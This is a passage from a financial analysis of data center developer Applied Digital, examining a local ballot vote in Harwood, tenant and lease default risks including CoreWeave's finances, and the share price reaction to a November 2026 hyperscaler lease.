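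Harwood gave the data center industry its only win in the ballot measures of November 3, 2026. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that voters elsewhere supported limits on data centers or expressed opposition to them in 40 of the 41 local contests that Ballotpedia tracked. *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites another firm's count of 45 measures, in which Harwood was also the only exception.

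The Harwood measure would have amended the city's charter to tighten the approval process for large industrial projects. Developers would have faced an independent technical review and at least one public hearing, and the city would have had to publish more information and justify its approvals in writing. Voters rejected the amendment by 325 to 105.

Greenwood's headline overstates what the vote shows about residents' views of data centers. Mayor Blake Hankey argued that the rules would also have affected other businesses and cost too much for a city of Harwood's size, so a resident could dislike data centers and still vote no. The regional chamber of commerce helped pay for mailers against the amendment, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026). Michael Swartz, who campaigned for the amendment, complained that the ballot summary made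 it sound more burdensome than it was.

The amendment wouldn't have affected the buildings already under construction, as even Swartz says, but it could have affected an expansion. The tenant at Polaris Forge 2 has the right of first refusal on another 800 MW, and Rogelberg reports that the site could grow from 160 acres to 900. Later phases might well have counted as new projects under the amendment, so its defeat probably makes expansion easier.

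Much of the anger in Harwood was about how the project began. Residents learned of it about three weeks before construction, Swartz told Rogelberg, and the mayors of Harwood and Fargo had signed nondisclosure agreements with Applied Digital in July 2025. Nick Phillips, an executive vice president at Applied Digital, replied that the company holds town halls and other meetings well beyond what the law requires. Secrecy may help a developer secure land and power before its competitors, but it also gives opponents a grievance separate from noise or electricity bills.

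In August 2025, neighboring Fargo tried to annex about 800 acres that included the site, and Hankey accused the city of going after Harwood's tax revenue, according to ENR. Fargo's mayor at the time, Tim Mahoney, said the city wanted leverage over Applied Digital in talks about infrastructure. Fargo's commissioners later agreed to drop the annexation, according to KVRR's *Fargo agrees to end annexation process of Applied Digital land*.

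Applied Digital may face more opposition elsewhere in North Dakota. On December 15, voters in Mandan, near Bismarck, will decide whether to ban data centers that need 25 MW or more (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). Another developer's plans prompted the measure, but a single data hall in an Applied Digital building is 25 MW. City votes like this probably couldn't apply to Polaris Forge 3, because Neigum doesn't expect any municipality to absorb the site. The state commission has more power over that campus than local voters do.

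Jeffrey Buchbinder, a strategist at the brokerage LPL Financial, expects political resistance to slow data center construction, though probably not before 2028. That seems reasonable for Applied Digital's existing campuses, where regulators and utilities threaten the schedule more than ballot measures do. The new lease is harder to judge because its location is undisclosed. If the site still needs zoning approval, local opposition could delay construction sooner than Buchbinder expects. Opposition is a greater risk to the campuses needed for the 2030 target, since Applied Digital will have to win approval for many of them after voters have had time to organize.

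## Who bears the loss if a tenant leaves or cannot pay

Once Applied Digital finishes a building, it depends on a single tenant for the building's income for 15 years or more. If that tenant leaves, the company's losses depend on when and why the tenant leaves and who else has promised to pay.

### What take-or-pay requires

Under a take-or-pay lease, the tenant owes rent once the landlord hands over a working hall. If the new tenant accepted a 25 MW hall and never installed a computer there, it would still owe the full base rent, which would be about $39 million in the first year if rent rises 3% a year, or $50 million if it is level. Its electricity bill would be much smaller, but Applied Digital only passes that money on to the utility.

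If the tenant stops paying, the landlord typically gives notice, waits for a grace period to pass and draws on any deposit or letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay on the tenant's behalf). It can then sue for the rent, or end the lease, find another tenant and claim the shortfall. If the tenant is a subsidiary with few assets, a guarantee from its parent company lets the landlord pursue the parent too.

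Take-or-pay doesn't help a landlord that delivers late, and it can't make an insolvent tenant pay.

The November lease is probably take-or-pay, like the company's other recent leases, but no published account confirms it. The label may matter less than it seems, because an ordinary commercial lease also makes the tenant pay for space it leaves empty. It would be more useful to know whether the tenant can end the lease early, and how much it would have to pay to do so.

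### If the building is late

Each month of delay would postpone $19 million to $25 million of rent. Applied Digital would still collect that rent later if the 18-year term starts at delivery. Until then, it would owe about $9 million a month in interest on $1.6 billion of debt at 7%. Data center leases commonly give tenants rent credits for late delivery.

Termination would be much worse, because Applied Digital would lose the rent and still have to finish the building if it had given lenders its usual completion guarantee. This is the only case where the parent company could lose considerably more than it has already invested in the project. Prior quotes the annual report's warning that the company might not find a new tenant "in a timely or profitable manner".

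Tenants rarely want to leave over a delay while capacity is scarce, because a late building is better than none. In November 2025, CoreWeave cut its revenue forecast because a developer was late with a data center, but the customer waiting for that capacity agreed to a later schedule. When demand weakens, however, a right to terminate for delay lets the tenant leave at little cost, just when the landlord will find it hard to replace them.

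If the lease is take-or-pay and the building opens on time, the unnamed tenant has to pay even if it no longer wants the capacity. Faisal writes that the tenant "must still want 150 megawatts of capacity" when the building opens in 2028, but this matters mainly if the building is late enough to release the tenant from the lease, or if the lease gives it some other way to leave.

### How often hyperscalers have backed out

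Hyperscalers have dropped data center plans several times since the start of 2025, though mostly before signing a lease:

- In February 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had canceled leases for a couple of hundred megawatts with at least two developers. They said Microsoft had used delays in buildings and power as a justification.
- A month later, TD Cowen said Microsoft had walked away from about 2 GW of projects in the United States and Europe over six months. Much of this was apparently under preliminary agreements rather than signed leases. Google and Meta took over some of the capacity.
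- In April 2025, Wells Fargo analysts reported that Amazon had paused some talks on new leases, mainly outside the United States. Amazon called this routine and had not canceled signed deals, according to the analysts.
- In March 2026, Bloomberg reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped a planned expansion of their campus in Abilene, Texas.

A preliminary agreement may not lead to a lease. In April 2024, Applied Digital announced a letter of intent with a hyperscaler for 400 MW at Ellendale, but it didn't sign a lease there until 13 months later, and that lease was with CoreWeave.

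These cases don't give a cancellation rate, because landlords and tenants seldom announce that a deal has ended, but they suggest that a signed lease is much harder to leave than a letter of intent. The Microsoft cancellations are the most worrying for the company because they involved signed leases and the kind of delay clause described in Applied Digital's annual report. Other companies wanted some of the space Microsoft gave up in 2025, but landlords may have more trouble finding new tenants if several hyperscalers cut back at once.

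### If the tenant pays to leave

Some leases let the tenant end the term early for a fee. A tenant without that right can still offer to pay the landlord to release it. Meta did this in 2023, paying British Land £149 million to give up a London office lease with about 18 years left.

The fee may not reach Applied Digital's shareholders. According to Prior, the 7% notes that paid for CoreWeave's third building require the company to use certain termination fees to repay the debt, unless it secures a replacement tenant. Lenders want this because the fee replaces the rent that would have repaid them.

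The new building's lenders may ask for something similar. If they had lent $1.6 billion and the tenant paid a $700 million fee to leave, about three years' rent at the lower starting rate, the debt would fall to $900 million. Interest at 7% would drop from $112 million a year to $63 million, but Applied Digital would have no rent to pay it with. Clearing the debt would take a fee of almost seven times the first year's rent.

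If Applied Digital found another tenant, it would not have to use the termination fee to repay debt, and it could end up with more money than if the first tenant had stayed, provided the new rent was close to the old. Otherwise, the fee would protect the lenders first, and the owners would be left with an empty building.

### If the tenant fails

A bankrupt tenant in the United States can choose whether to keep a lease. It has up to 210 days to decide, or longer if the landlord agrees, and must generally pay rent in the meantime. To keep the lease, it has to make up any missed payments and accept the original terms. If it rejects the lease, the landlord gets the building back and a claim for damages.

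Bankruptcy law limits how much rent a landlord can claim from a bankrupt tenant. The landlord can claim rent already overdue, plus future rent for one year or 15% of the remaining term, whichever is greater, up to three years. Courts disagree on whether the 15% applies to the time left on the lease or to the rent due over that time.

CoreWeave still owes about $6.6 billion on its first two leases. If it rejected both in bankruptcy now, Applied Digital's claim for future rent would be about $0.8 billion to $1.0 billion. Bankrupt companies rarely pay unsecured creditors in full, so Applied Digital might recover less than half of that claim.

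A parent guarantee helps if the subsidiary fails but the parent stays solvent, because the cap doesn't limit what the parent then owes. If the parent is bankrupt too, courts have generally applied the same cap to the guarantee.

Applied Digital could also lease the building to someone else. For the $2 billion building in the earlier financing example, a new tenant would have to pay about $133 million a year, or 58% of the $231 million starting rent, to cover running costs and interest at 7%. Principal payments of around $100 million would raise the amount needed to slightly more than the starting rent, so even a modest rent cut could leave the owners putting in cash or negotiating with lenders.

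The building's owners, Applied Digital and possibly Macquarie, take the first loss. Lenders lose money only if the rent and the value of the building are too low to repay them. Once the building is complete, lenders generally can't make Applied Digital, the parent company, pay the shortfall, so it could hand over the building and keep its other campuses. Borrowing for those campuses would probably be harder afterward.

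### CoreWeave's finances

CoreWeave is the tenant most likely to test these protections. Its revenue rose 168% to $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026). But Scott reports that it expects to pay $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion in interest in the fourth quarter, around 30% of third-quarter revenue. One analyst quoted by Dina called it "a structurally challenged business".

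CoreWeave owed $35.6 billion at the end of June (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny*, 2026). Interest of $1.1 billion a quarter would be more than 12% a year on that amount, so it has probably borrowed much more since then.

CoreWeave's bonds have fallen sharply in price, which raises their yield, the return a new buyer would earn if the company paid in full. The yield on its October 2031 bond briefly passed 16% in mid-October (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave Bond Yield Briefly Tops 16% as Earnings Week Begins*, 2026). The average yield on debt rated below investment grade was 8.41% that week, an 18-month high (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise*, 2026). The table compares the main yields and interest rates.

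| Debt | Date | Yield or interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Digital's notes on CoreWeave's third building | June 2026 | 7% |
| CoreWeave's own bond, when issued | June 2026 | 9.675% |
| The same bond | mid-October 2026 | about 15% to 16% |
| CoreWeave's 2031 bonds, probably the same issue | November 25, 2026 | reportedly near 18% |
| Planned CoreWeave loan backed by Meta's name | November 2026 | about 7% |

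At an 18% yield, the bond would sell for about 74 cents on the dollar. If government bonds yield 4% and bondholders recover 40% in a default, that price would imply a roughly one-in-five chance of default each year. This estimate probably overstates the chance of default, because investors also demand extra return for holding a risky and volatile bond.

The planned loan shows that lenders still trust some of CoreWeave's contracts much more than CoreWeave itself. Ehsan (2026), in *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan*, argues that the gap in rates shows who is really responsible for the debt. CoreWeave has ruled out new unsecured borrowing for now, so it will depend more on loans tied to particular customers. This could leave less for its other creditors if it fails.

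### Does take-or-pay protect Applied Digital from CoreWeave?

CoreWeave's take-or-pay lease protects Applied Digital if CoreWeave has the money but no longer wants the space. If CoreWeave runs out of money, Applied Digital could lose all the rent still due, except what it can recover from CoreWeave or a new tenant. Scott's argument that Applied Digital's "direct contractual exposure is limited" because the lease is take-or-pay is therefore misleading, but Scott is right that the real risk is whether CoreWeave's lenders keep supporting it.

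Better protection comes from changes Applied Digital made to the leases on the first two buildings in early 2026. The company moved the leases to a special-purpose CoreWeave subsidiary when CoreWeave refinanced related debt. That debt was rated A3, five steps above CoreWeave's own BB. CoreWeave, Inc. also gave "springing" guarantees, which usually take effect when a specified event occurs, and posted a $50 million letter of credit for the 100 MW building.

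The subsidiary is probably the most valuable of these. Loans of this kind usually rely on payments from a strong customer, and the computers can't generate those payments without a building, so the lenders have good reason to want the rent paid even if the parent company is in trouble. This makes Applied Digital safer than CoreWeave's bondholders, and an 18% yield would overstate its risk.

Applied Digital would need the guarantees most if CoreWeave went bankrupt, but they would also be weakest then, because CoreWeave would have many other creditors. The letter of credit would cover only about four months of cash rent on the 100 MW building. Applied Digital still leaves CoreWeave's leases out of its reported investment-grade share, which suggests that it doesn't regard the changes as a full substitute for a stronger tenant either.

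CoreWeave might also keep the leases in a bankruptcy. Its starting rent is below the estimated starting rent in the November lease, so it would have trouble finding the same space for less. If it did leave, Applied Digital might be able to charge the next tenant more. But both possibilities depend on demand for AI computing staying strong. If CoreWeave fails because that demand has collapsed, it will have less reason to keep the buildings, and Applied Digital will have fewer potential tenants.

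The new lease cut CoreWeave's share of Applied Digital's contracted revenue to about 26%, but Applied Digital depends on CoreWeave more than that in the short term. CoreWeave currently pays all the AI rent Applied Digital receives. If the hyperscalers' buildings open on time, that share should fall to just under 40% in fiscal 2028 and around a quarter in fiscal 2029.

Even if CoreWeave never misses a payment, Applied Digital could have to pay more to borrow if lenders become less comfortable with CoreWeave. Stan (2026), in *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*, described how quickly lenders had become more comfortable with CoreWeave's buildings by June. The rise in CoreWeave's bond yields since then suggests that this could reverse just as quickly. In 2030 and 2031, Applied Digital has to repay or refinance most of the $3.9 billion it borrowed against those buildings.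 CoreWeave's own bond falls due in October 2031, so both companies may need new loans at about the same time. Each extra percentage point of interest would cost Applied Digital up to $39 million a year.

### How strong are the investment-grade tenants?

An investment-grade tenant is much less likely to fail than a lower-rated one. In S&P's long-run records, around 4% of companies rated BBB defaulted within 15 years, compared with around 14% of those rated BB. But an 18-year lease is long enough for a tenant's rating to change several times.

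The "investment grade" label also covers a wide range of credit ratings. In 2025, S&P rated Meta AA-, five steps above Oracle's BBB, and had a negative outlook on Oracle, meaning a downgrade was possible. The investment-grade tenant in the November lease could be as creditworthy as Meta or only a step or two from losing the label.

Heavy AI spending is putting some pressure on these companies. Prior cites Bloomberg estimates that the six largest US hyperscalers will have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations generate minus what it spends on buildings and equipment. When it is negative, the company has to borrow, sell shares or use savings to keep building at the same rate.

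Hyperscalers aren't necessarily close to missing rent payments. They could quickly improve their cash flow by stopping most new construction, and they could still run their existing businesses. Meta spent about $72 billion on capital projects in 2025. The November lease's average rent of $300 million a year is about 0.4% of that. Any of the largest hyperscalers could afford to pay for 150 MW it didn't use.

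A spending cut is more likely to hurt Applied Digital through its future leases. Hyperscalers that need to save cash would probably sign fewer new leases, use any termination rights they have and bargain harder over renewals. The tenant at Polaris Forge 2 might also decline its option on another 800 MW. Applied Digital's plans for 2030 could therefore fail even if tenants honor its existing contracts.

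### If the tenant does not renew

If the building opens in 2028, the base term will end in 2046. The tenant could then leave without paying anything more, and Applied Digital would lose the other $7.3 billion in the headline total. In its June release on Delta Forge 2, the company warned that it "will not recognize further revenue" from customers that don't renew.

No large AI data center has reached the end of a lease this long, so there is no good record for estimating the odds that the tenant will stay. The tenant will have reason to stay because the site will probably still have a large power connection, and moving thousands of racks would be expensive and disruptive. But the generators, cooling and electrical equipment will be near the end of their lives, and the halls may not suit the computers of the 2040s without a costly refit.

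The rent on renewal will also affect whether the tenant stays. If rent rises 3% a year throughout, the tenant would pay about $393 million in the first renewal year, slightly more than the year before. If rent is level until then, it would rise 62% on renewal, giving the tenant a strong reason to negotiate or leave.

The renewal option favors the tenant. If market rents in 2046 are above the agreed renewal price, the tenant can stay at that price, and if they are below it, the tenant can threaten to leave unless Applied Digital accepts less.

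Lenders should be owed little by then. If Applied Digital repays 6.5% of the original debt each year, the rate due on its first two note issues in fiscal 2029, it would pay off the loan in a little over 15 years. The owners would bear the loss from an empty building.

The owners could still earn a reasonable return if the tenant doesn't renew. If the building costs $2 billion and they keep 91% of the base-term rent, they would earn roughly 10.5% to 12% a year over the 18 years, even if the building were worthless at the end. This estimate ignores taxes and the construction period, which would reduce the return. Making money also depends on the building costing about what the company's borrowing suggests and the tenant paying for the full 18 years.

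A landlord can also ask the tenant to cover part of the loss if it leaves. In 2025, Meta agreed to leases with a first term of only four years for its Hyperion campus in Louisiana. In return, it promised to pay the owners, up to a limit, if it leaves during the first 16 years and the campus has lost too much value. The November lease has a much longer first term, so Applied Digital may have had less reason to ask for such a promise. Without one, Applied Digital and any co-owners would bear the whole loss if the building were outdated in 2046.

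## Why the share price jumped and fell back

Applied Digital's common shareholders rank behind its lenders and Macquarie, so the share price reacts strongly to news about AI demand or the cost of debt. The company announced the lease on the first trading day after one of the worst weeks for US stocks since the 2008 financial crisis.

The table shows the share price over those days. Friday's and Monday's closes come from Prior, and Tuesday's comes from Scott. Thursday's close and Monday's peak are calculated from the percentage changes.

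| Date | Price | Change from previous close |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, November 19, close | about $13.98 | |
| Friday, November 20, close | $11.49 | down 17.8% |
| Monday, November 23, peak | about $15.05 | up 31% |
| Monday, November 23, close | $13.82 | up 20.3% |
| Tuesday, November 24, close | $12.22 | down 11.6% |

Applied Digital's shares fell 17.8% on Friday to their lowest close in a year. They needed to rise 21.7% to recover that loss, and Monday's gain left them slightly below Thursday's close. At the end of Tuesday, they were only 73 cents, or about 6%, above Friday's close and almost a fifth below Monday's peak.

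### What was moving AI shares

The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.3% on Friday. Nvidia fell 14% after reports that the SEC was examining its accounting, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026). *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* (Troise and Veiga, 2026) also cites broader worries about high share prices and heavy spending on AI. Candidates who wanted to slow data center construction had just won federal and state elections, which added to those worries.

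Nvidia had also lost its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who resigned about 11 days before the lease announcement over a personal scandal that raised national security questions.

Similar companies fell about as much as Applied Digital, so its fall needs no separate explanation. IREN fell 18.0% on Friday and Cipher Digital 16.1%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave Falls to a One-Year Low as AI Infrastructure Sells Off* (2026).

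On Monday, Nvidia reinstated Huang and its shares rose 31.5%. Morningstar's *AI Stocks Surge After Huang Returns to Nvidia* (2026), a Dow Jones report, says his return set off the whole rally. Newsday's *US stocks surge and recover half of last week's plunge* (2026), an Associated Press report, adds that stock futures were already pointing to a rebound before the news.

Huang's return had little direct bearing on Applied Digital, a landlord in North Dakota and Louisiana, but investors were buying almost anything connected with AI construction. Caterpillar, which makes construction equipment, rose 7.2%, and GE Vernova, which makes power equipment, rose 8.2%. Applied Digital's shares would very probably have risen without a new lease.

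The same group fell on Tuesday. By 11:40 a.m., Applied Digital was down 10.6%, IREN 10.9% and CoreWeave 10.3%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cipher Digital (CIFR) Stock Falls 12.5% Today* (2026). *Applied Digital Is Down 33% in a Month* (Moadel, 2026) describes AI shares as giving back part of Monday's rally. Neither article suggests that investors had found a problem with the lease overnight.

### How much of Monday's rise came from the lease?

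Early headlines attributed the jump to the lease, but CoreWeave's shares rose almost as much that morning without the company having signed anything. *Applied Digital vermietet Rechenzentrum für 5,4 Mrd. Dollar* (Seyfferth, 2026) reported a 23% rise shortly after trading opened, and International Business Times' *Applied Digital Stock Surges 26%* (2026) followed about half an hour later. At 10:13 a.m., Applied Digital was up 25.7% and CoreWeave was up 23.1%.

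The best evidence that the lease raised the share price comes from premarket trading. At 8:06 a.m. New York time, Applied Digital was already up 15%, which Eastmoney's *数据中心基础设施企业Applied Digital股价涨幅扩大至15%* (2026) linked to the agreement with a hyperscaler. If Nvidia had not yet announced Huang's return, the lease probably caused much of that rise. But the exact time of Nvidia's announcement isn't clear from the news reports, and a few buyers can move a price a long way before regular trading starts.

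A more systematic approach is to calculate the abnormal return, the part of a share's return that its usual sensitivity to the sector doesn't predict:

abnormal return = actual return − (sensitivity × sector return)

A sensitivity of 2 means the share tends to move 2% when the sector moves 1%. Researchers normally estimate it from several months of daily returns before the event and also allow for the share's average daily drift, which is too small to matter here.

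A cruder estimate of the stock's sensitivity to the sector comes from Friday, when the S&P 500 technology sector fell 7.11% and Applied Digital fell 17.8%, a ratio of 2.5. On Monday, the sector rose 9.03%, according to Global Times' *US stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026). The table shows the abnormal return at a sensitivity of 2.5 and at two lower ones. The dollar amounts assume the 297 million shares outstanding at the end of August.

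| Assumed sensitivity | Predicted return on Monday | Abnormal return | Change in market value beyond the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 13.5% | +6.7 points | about +$230 million |
| 2.0 | 18.1% | +2.2 points | about +$75 million |
| 2.5 | 22.6% | −2.3 points | about −$80 million |

If Applied Digital's shares typically move 2.25 times as much as the sector, the sector's gain explains their whole rise on the day the company announced the $5.4 billion lease. At a lower multiple, the sector explains only part of the rise, and the lease could account for the rest. At a higher multiple, the shares rose less than the sector's gain would predict.

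A sensitivity above 2 is plausible because of the company's debt. On Friday, the shares were worth about $3.4 billion, and Applied Digital had $6.26 billion of long-term debt and $2.95 billion of cash. Lenders are owed the same amount whatever happens to the value of the business, so shareholders absorb the changes. A 1% change in the value of the business would move the shares by 2% to 3%, depending on whether the cash is subtracted from the debt. At the May high, when the shares were worth about $14 billion, the same 1% would have moved them by less than 1.4%. A sensitivity estimated from several months of past returns might therefore be too low for November.

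### Comparing Friday and Monday together

Combining the two days avoids much of the problem. The sector ended almost where it began, so it should have had little net effect on Applied Digital's share price under any reasonable assumption about how strongly the stock responds to the sector.

| | Friday | Monday | Both days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Digital | −17.8% | +20.3% | −1.1% |
| CoreWeave | −12.0% | +22.3% | +7.6% |
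| Nvidia | −14.0% | +31.5% | +13.1% |
| S&P 500 technology sector | −7.1% | +9.0% | +1.3% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −5.3% | +6.5% | +0.9% |

Despite the lease, Applied Digital finished about two percentage points behind the technology sector. If the lease added much on Monday, the shares must have lost a similar amount on Friday for reasons unrelated to the wider sector. That is possible, since investors sold former bitcoin miners especially heavily that day, but Applied Digital had no obvious bad news of its own.

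The lease's apparent effect on the share price depends on which company Applied Digital is compared with. On Tuesday afternoon, CoreWeave was trading at $42.32, up 7.1% from Friday's close, and Applied Digital was at $12.28, up 6.9%. This comparison suggests that the lease added nothing to Applied Digital's share price, although CoreWeave buys Nvidia's chips and had more to gain from Huang's return.

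Cipher Digital, whose business is closer to Applied Digital's, did worse. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cipher Digital Breaks to a New Yearly Low at $5.44* (2026) gives its Friday price as $5.44. By late Tuesday morning it had fallen about 2% to $5.33, while Applied Digital was still several percent above Friday's close. The lease could explain the difference, but so could news about Cipher.

The lease probably added between 0% and 7% to Monday's price, more likely in the lower half of that range. It is hard to be more precise from a single day because Applied Digital's shares often move a lot without a new lease. They rose 9.4% on October 27 (Walen, 2026, *Applied Digital (NASDAQ:APLD) Shares Climb 9.4%*) and 9.8% on a day in early November (Rich, 2026, *Applied Digital (NASDAQ:APLD) Stock Price Up 9.8%*). An abnormal return of two or three percentage points is well within that ordinary variation. Researchers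 who study share price reactions usually average over many announcements so that the noise cancels out.

Minutes before announcing the lease, Applied Digital also announced its $300 million bridge loan for Delta Forge 1. Investors worried about funding may have cared as much about the loan as about the lease, and the daily return doesn't show how much each announcement moved the share price.

The two causes may also have reinforced each other, in which case part of the rise can't be attributed to either one alone. A rally in AI shares makes it easier for Applied Digital to raise money for the new building, so the lease was worth more on Monday than it would have been on Friday.

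### How the shares reacted to earlier leases

Applied Digital's shares also rose after earlier lease announcements, though less than they did in November.

| Lease | Contracted revenue | Share price rise |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris Forge 2, October 2025 | about $5.0 billion | 7% |
| Delta Forge 1, April 2026 | about $7.5 billion | 10% to 12% |
| Delta Forge 2, June 2026 | about $5.2 billion | 7.8% |
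| New lease, November 2026 | about $5.4 billion | 20.3% |

The October figure comes from Parameter's *applied digital secures 5 billion hyperscaler lease for ai data center* and the June figure from Prior. The Energy Mag's *Applied Digital Stock Jumps 10% on $7.5B AI Hyperscaler Lease* reports a 10% rise for April and Parameter reports about 12%, probably because they checked the price at different times. The reaction to the Polaris Forge 3 lease in May is less clear, but the shares reached their high eight days after the company signed it.

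If the November lease raised the shares by the usual 7% to 12%, the sector's rise would have to account for the other 8 to 13 points of Monday's gain. That implies a sensitivity to the sector of about 0.9 to 1.5, which is low for a company with this much debt. The November lease therefore probably had a smaller effect than the earlier leases, despite its higher rent. The figures for the earlier leases are also not adjusted for market moves, so some of those rises may have had little to do with the leases.

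Percentages also exaggerate the November reaction because the share price was so low. Monday's 20.3% rise added $2.33 a share, or about $0.7 billion in total. In June, investors were converting preferred stock at about $45.50 a share. If the market price was similar, the 7.8% rise that came with the June announcement added more, about $3.30 a share or just over $0.9 billion, although the June lease brings in less money for more capacity.

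### What the lease might be worth to shareholders

The lease benefits shareholders only by the amount its rent is worth above the cost of the building. That amount can be estimated roughly from the earlier financing example, in which debt and Macquarie money fund a $2 billion building at an average cost of 8.2% a year. Discounted at that rate to the day of signing, the 18-year lease is worth about $0.3 billion more than the building if rent rises 3% a year, and about $0.5 billion more if rent stays level.

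That is 10% to 14% of the company's market value on Friday. Monday's full gain of $0.7 billion would have been too high a value for the lease alone, and the $0.2 billion that remained on Tuesday would be somewhat low.

The estimate is uncertain. A 10% cost overrun would reduce it by almost $0.2 billion, and Macquarie may own part of the profit. Lease renewals would increase it, but investors can't count on them.

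Shareholders may also have expected a lease like this one. Applied Digital had been marketing more than 1.7 GW of additional grid-connected power since May, so the share price probably already included some value for future leases. An announcement should move the price only to the extent that the news differs from what investors expected. A profitable lease can therefore produce a small abnormal return, and Tuesday's fall does not show that the deal was bad.

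Sirois, who owns the shares, compares the company's market value of about $4.18 billion with the roughly $36 billion of contracted revenue it had before the new lease, and calls the gap a "call option". A call option is a right to buy something at a fixed price, so its owner can gain a lot but lose only what the option cost. The analogy works in one respect, because shareholders would keep most of the gains if the buildings succeed and can't lose more than they paid.

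The size of the gap is misleading, though, because construction and financing costs come out of contracted revenue first. A landlord whose rent barely covered those costs could have $36 billion in contracted revenue and shares worth almost nothing.

### Analysts' price targets

Two investment firms lowered their price targets just after the announcement, and two left theirs unchanged. A price target is an analyst's estimate of what a share will be worth, usually in about a year.

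| Firm | Old target | New target | Above Tuesday's close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucid Capital | $83 | $40 | 227% |
| Roth Capital | $35 | $28 | 129% |
| Needham | $70 | $70 | 473% |
| JonesTrading | $70 | $70 | 473% |

Lucid cut its price target by more than half on the day of the lease but kept its buy rating. The old target was more than seven times Friday's close, so Lucid may have been adjusting to the share price rather than rejecting the deal. Roth cut its target on Tuesday but welcomed the higher rent. Moadel reports that Needham and JonesTrading also recommended buying.

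The highest of these targets is two and a half times the lowest, which suggests that the firms disagree about much more than one building. They all expect the share price to at least double, but targets often lag behind a falling price, as Lucid's did, so they are weak evidence of a coming recovery.

Lucid's $40 target depends on investors valuing Applied Digital's sales more highly, as well as on rent arriving on schedule, which Scott argues is the main factor. Scott calculates that $40 would value the company at about 6 times its expected sales in fiscal 2028. At Monday's close, the shares cost 4.1 times expected sales for the coming year. For the shares to reach $40, sales would have to roughly double and that multiple would have to rise by nearly 50%. If Applied Digital issued many more shares, sales would have to grow even faster.

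Scott also points out that the shares had traded at an average of 11 times expected sales over three years. They aren't necessarily cheap at 4.1 times, because the ratio excludes debt and the company has since borrowed heavily. The ratio also counts a dollar of low-margin fit-out work the same as a dollar of rent. Analysts expect Applied Digital to keep losing money through fiscal 2029, so investors can't yet use the more usual ratio of share price to profit.

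### What executives did in October

When executives buy shares, it is often a sign of confidence, since they know the business better than outside investors. Insider Monkey's *Applied Digital Corp. (APLD)* lists filings on October 19 for Wes Cummins and company president Jason Zhang, and on October 15 for director Richard Nottenburg.

The list gives dates but not the type of transaction. US executives and directors have to report sales and stock awards as well as purchases, so the dates alone don't show that anyone bought shares.

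Even confirmed purchases would be weak evidence about the November lease, which came five weeks later. Someone who bought at about the October 23 closing price of $18.25 would also have lost a third of their money by November 24.

### From the May high to early December

The November sell-off was only the last part of a much longer fall. Applied Digital finished 2025 at $24.52 and roughly doubled to a high of $49.65 on May 28, 2026, according to Prior. Sirois puts the high at $50.73, which may be a peak during the day rather than a closing price. The price had fallen 63% by October 23 and 77% by November 20, so more than four-fifths of the drop in dollars happened before Huang resigned from Nvidia.

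Investors seem to have become much less willing to pay for a company with heavy construction spending and growing debt. High interest rates probably contributed. The yield on 10-year US government bonds closed at 5.05% on November 19, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise its rate again in December. A general decline in stocks can't explain most of the fall, because the S&P 500 was still setting records as late as October 6. New shares can't explain it either, because the total number of shares grew by only about 3% between May and August.

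Over the same six months, Applied Digital's contracted revenue rose from about $31 billion to $41 billion, but its market value fell from about $14 billion to less than $4 billion, so signing leases was evidently not enough to support the share price.

The shares remained volatile after the week of the announcement. On November 30, Applied Digital was up 8.1% by 3 p.m., less than Cipher's 12.1%, IREN's 11.2% or CoreWeave's 10.9%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cipher Digital (CIFR) Stock Jumps 12.1% Today* (2026). On December 5, Prior wrote that the shares had fallen about 46% over the past year and traded at about 5 times annual sales. Sales in the four quarters to August were roughly $0.9 billion, so the share price was probably between $13 and $16, a little above the November 24 close.

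Prior also cites a calculation that a 5% holding of Applied Digital caused more than a third of the price swings in a diversified portfolio of stocks and bonds over three years.
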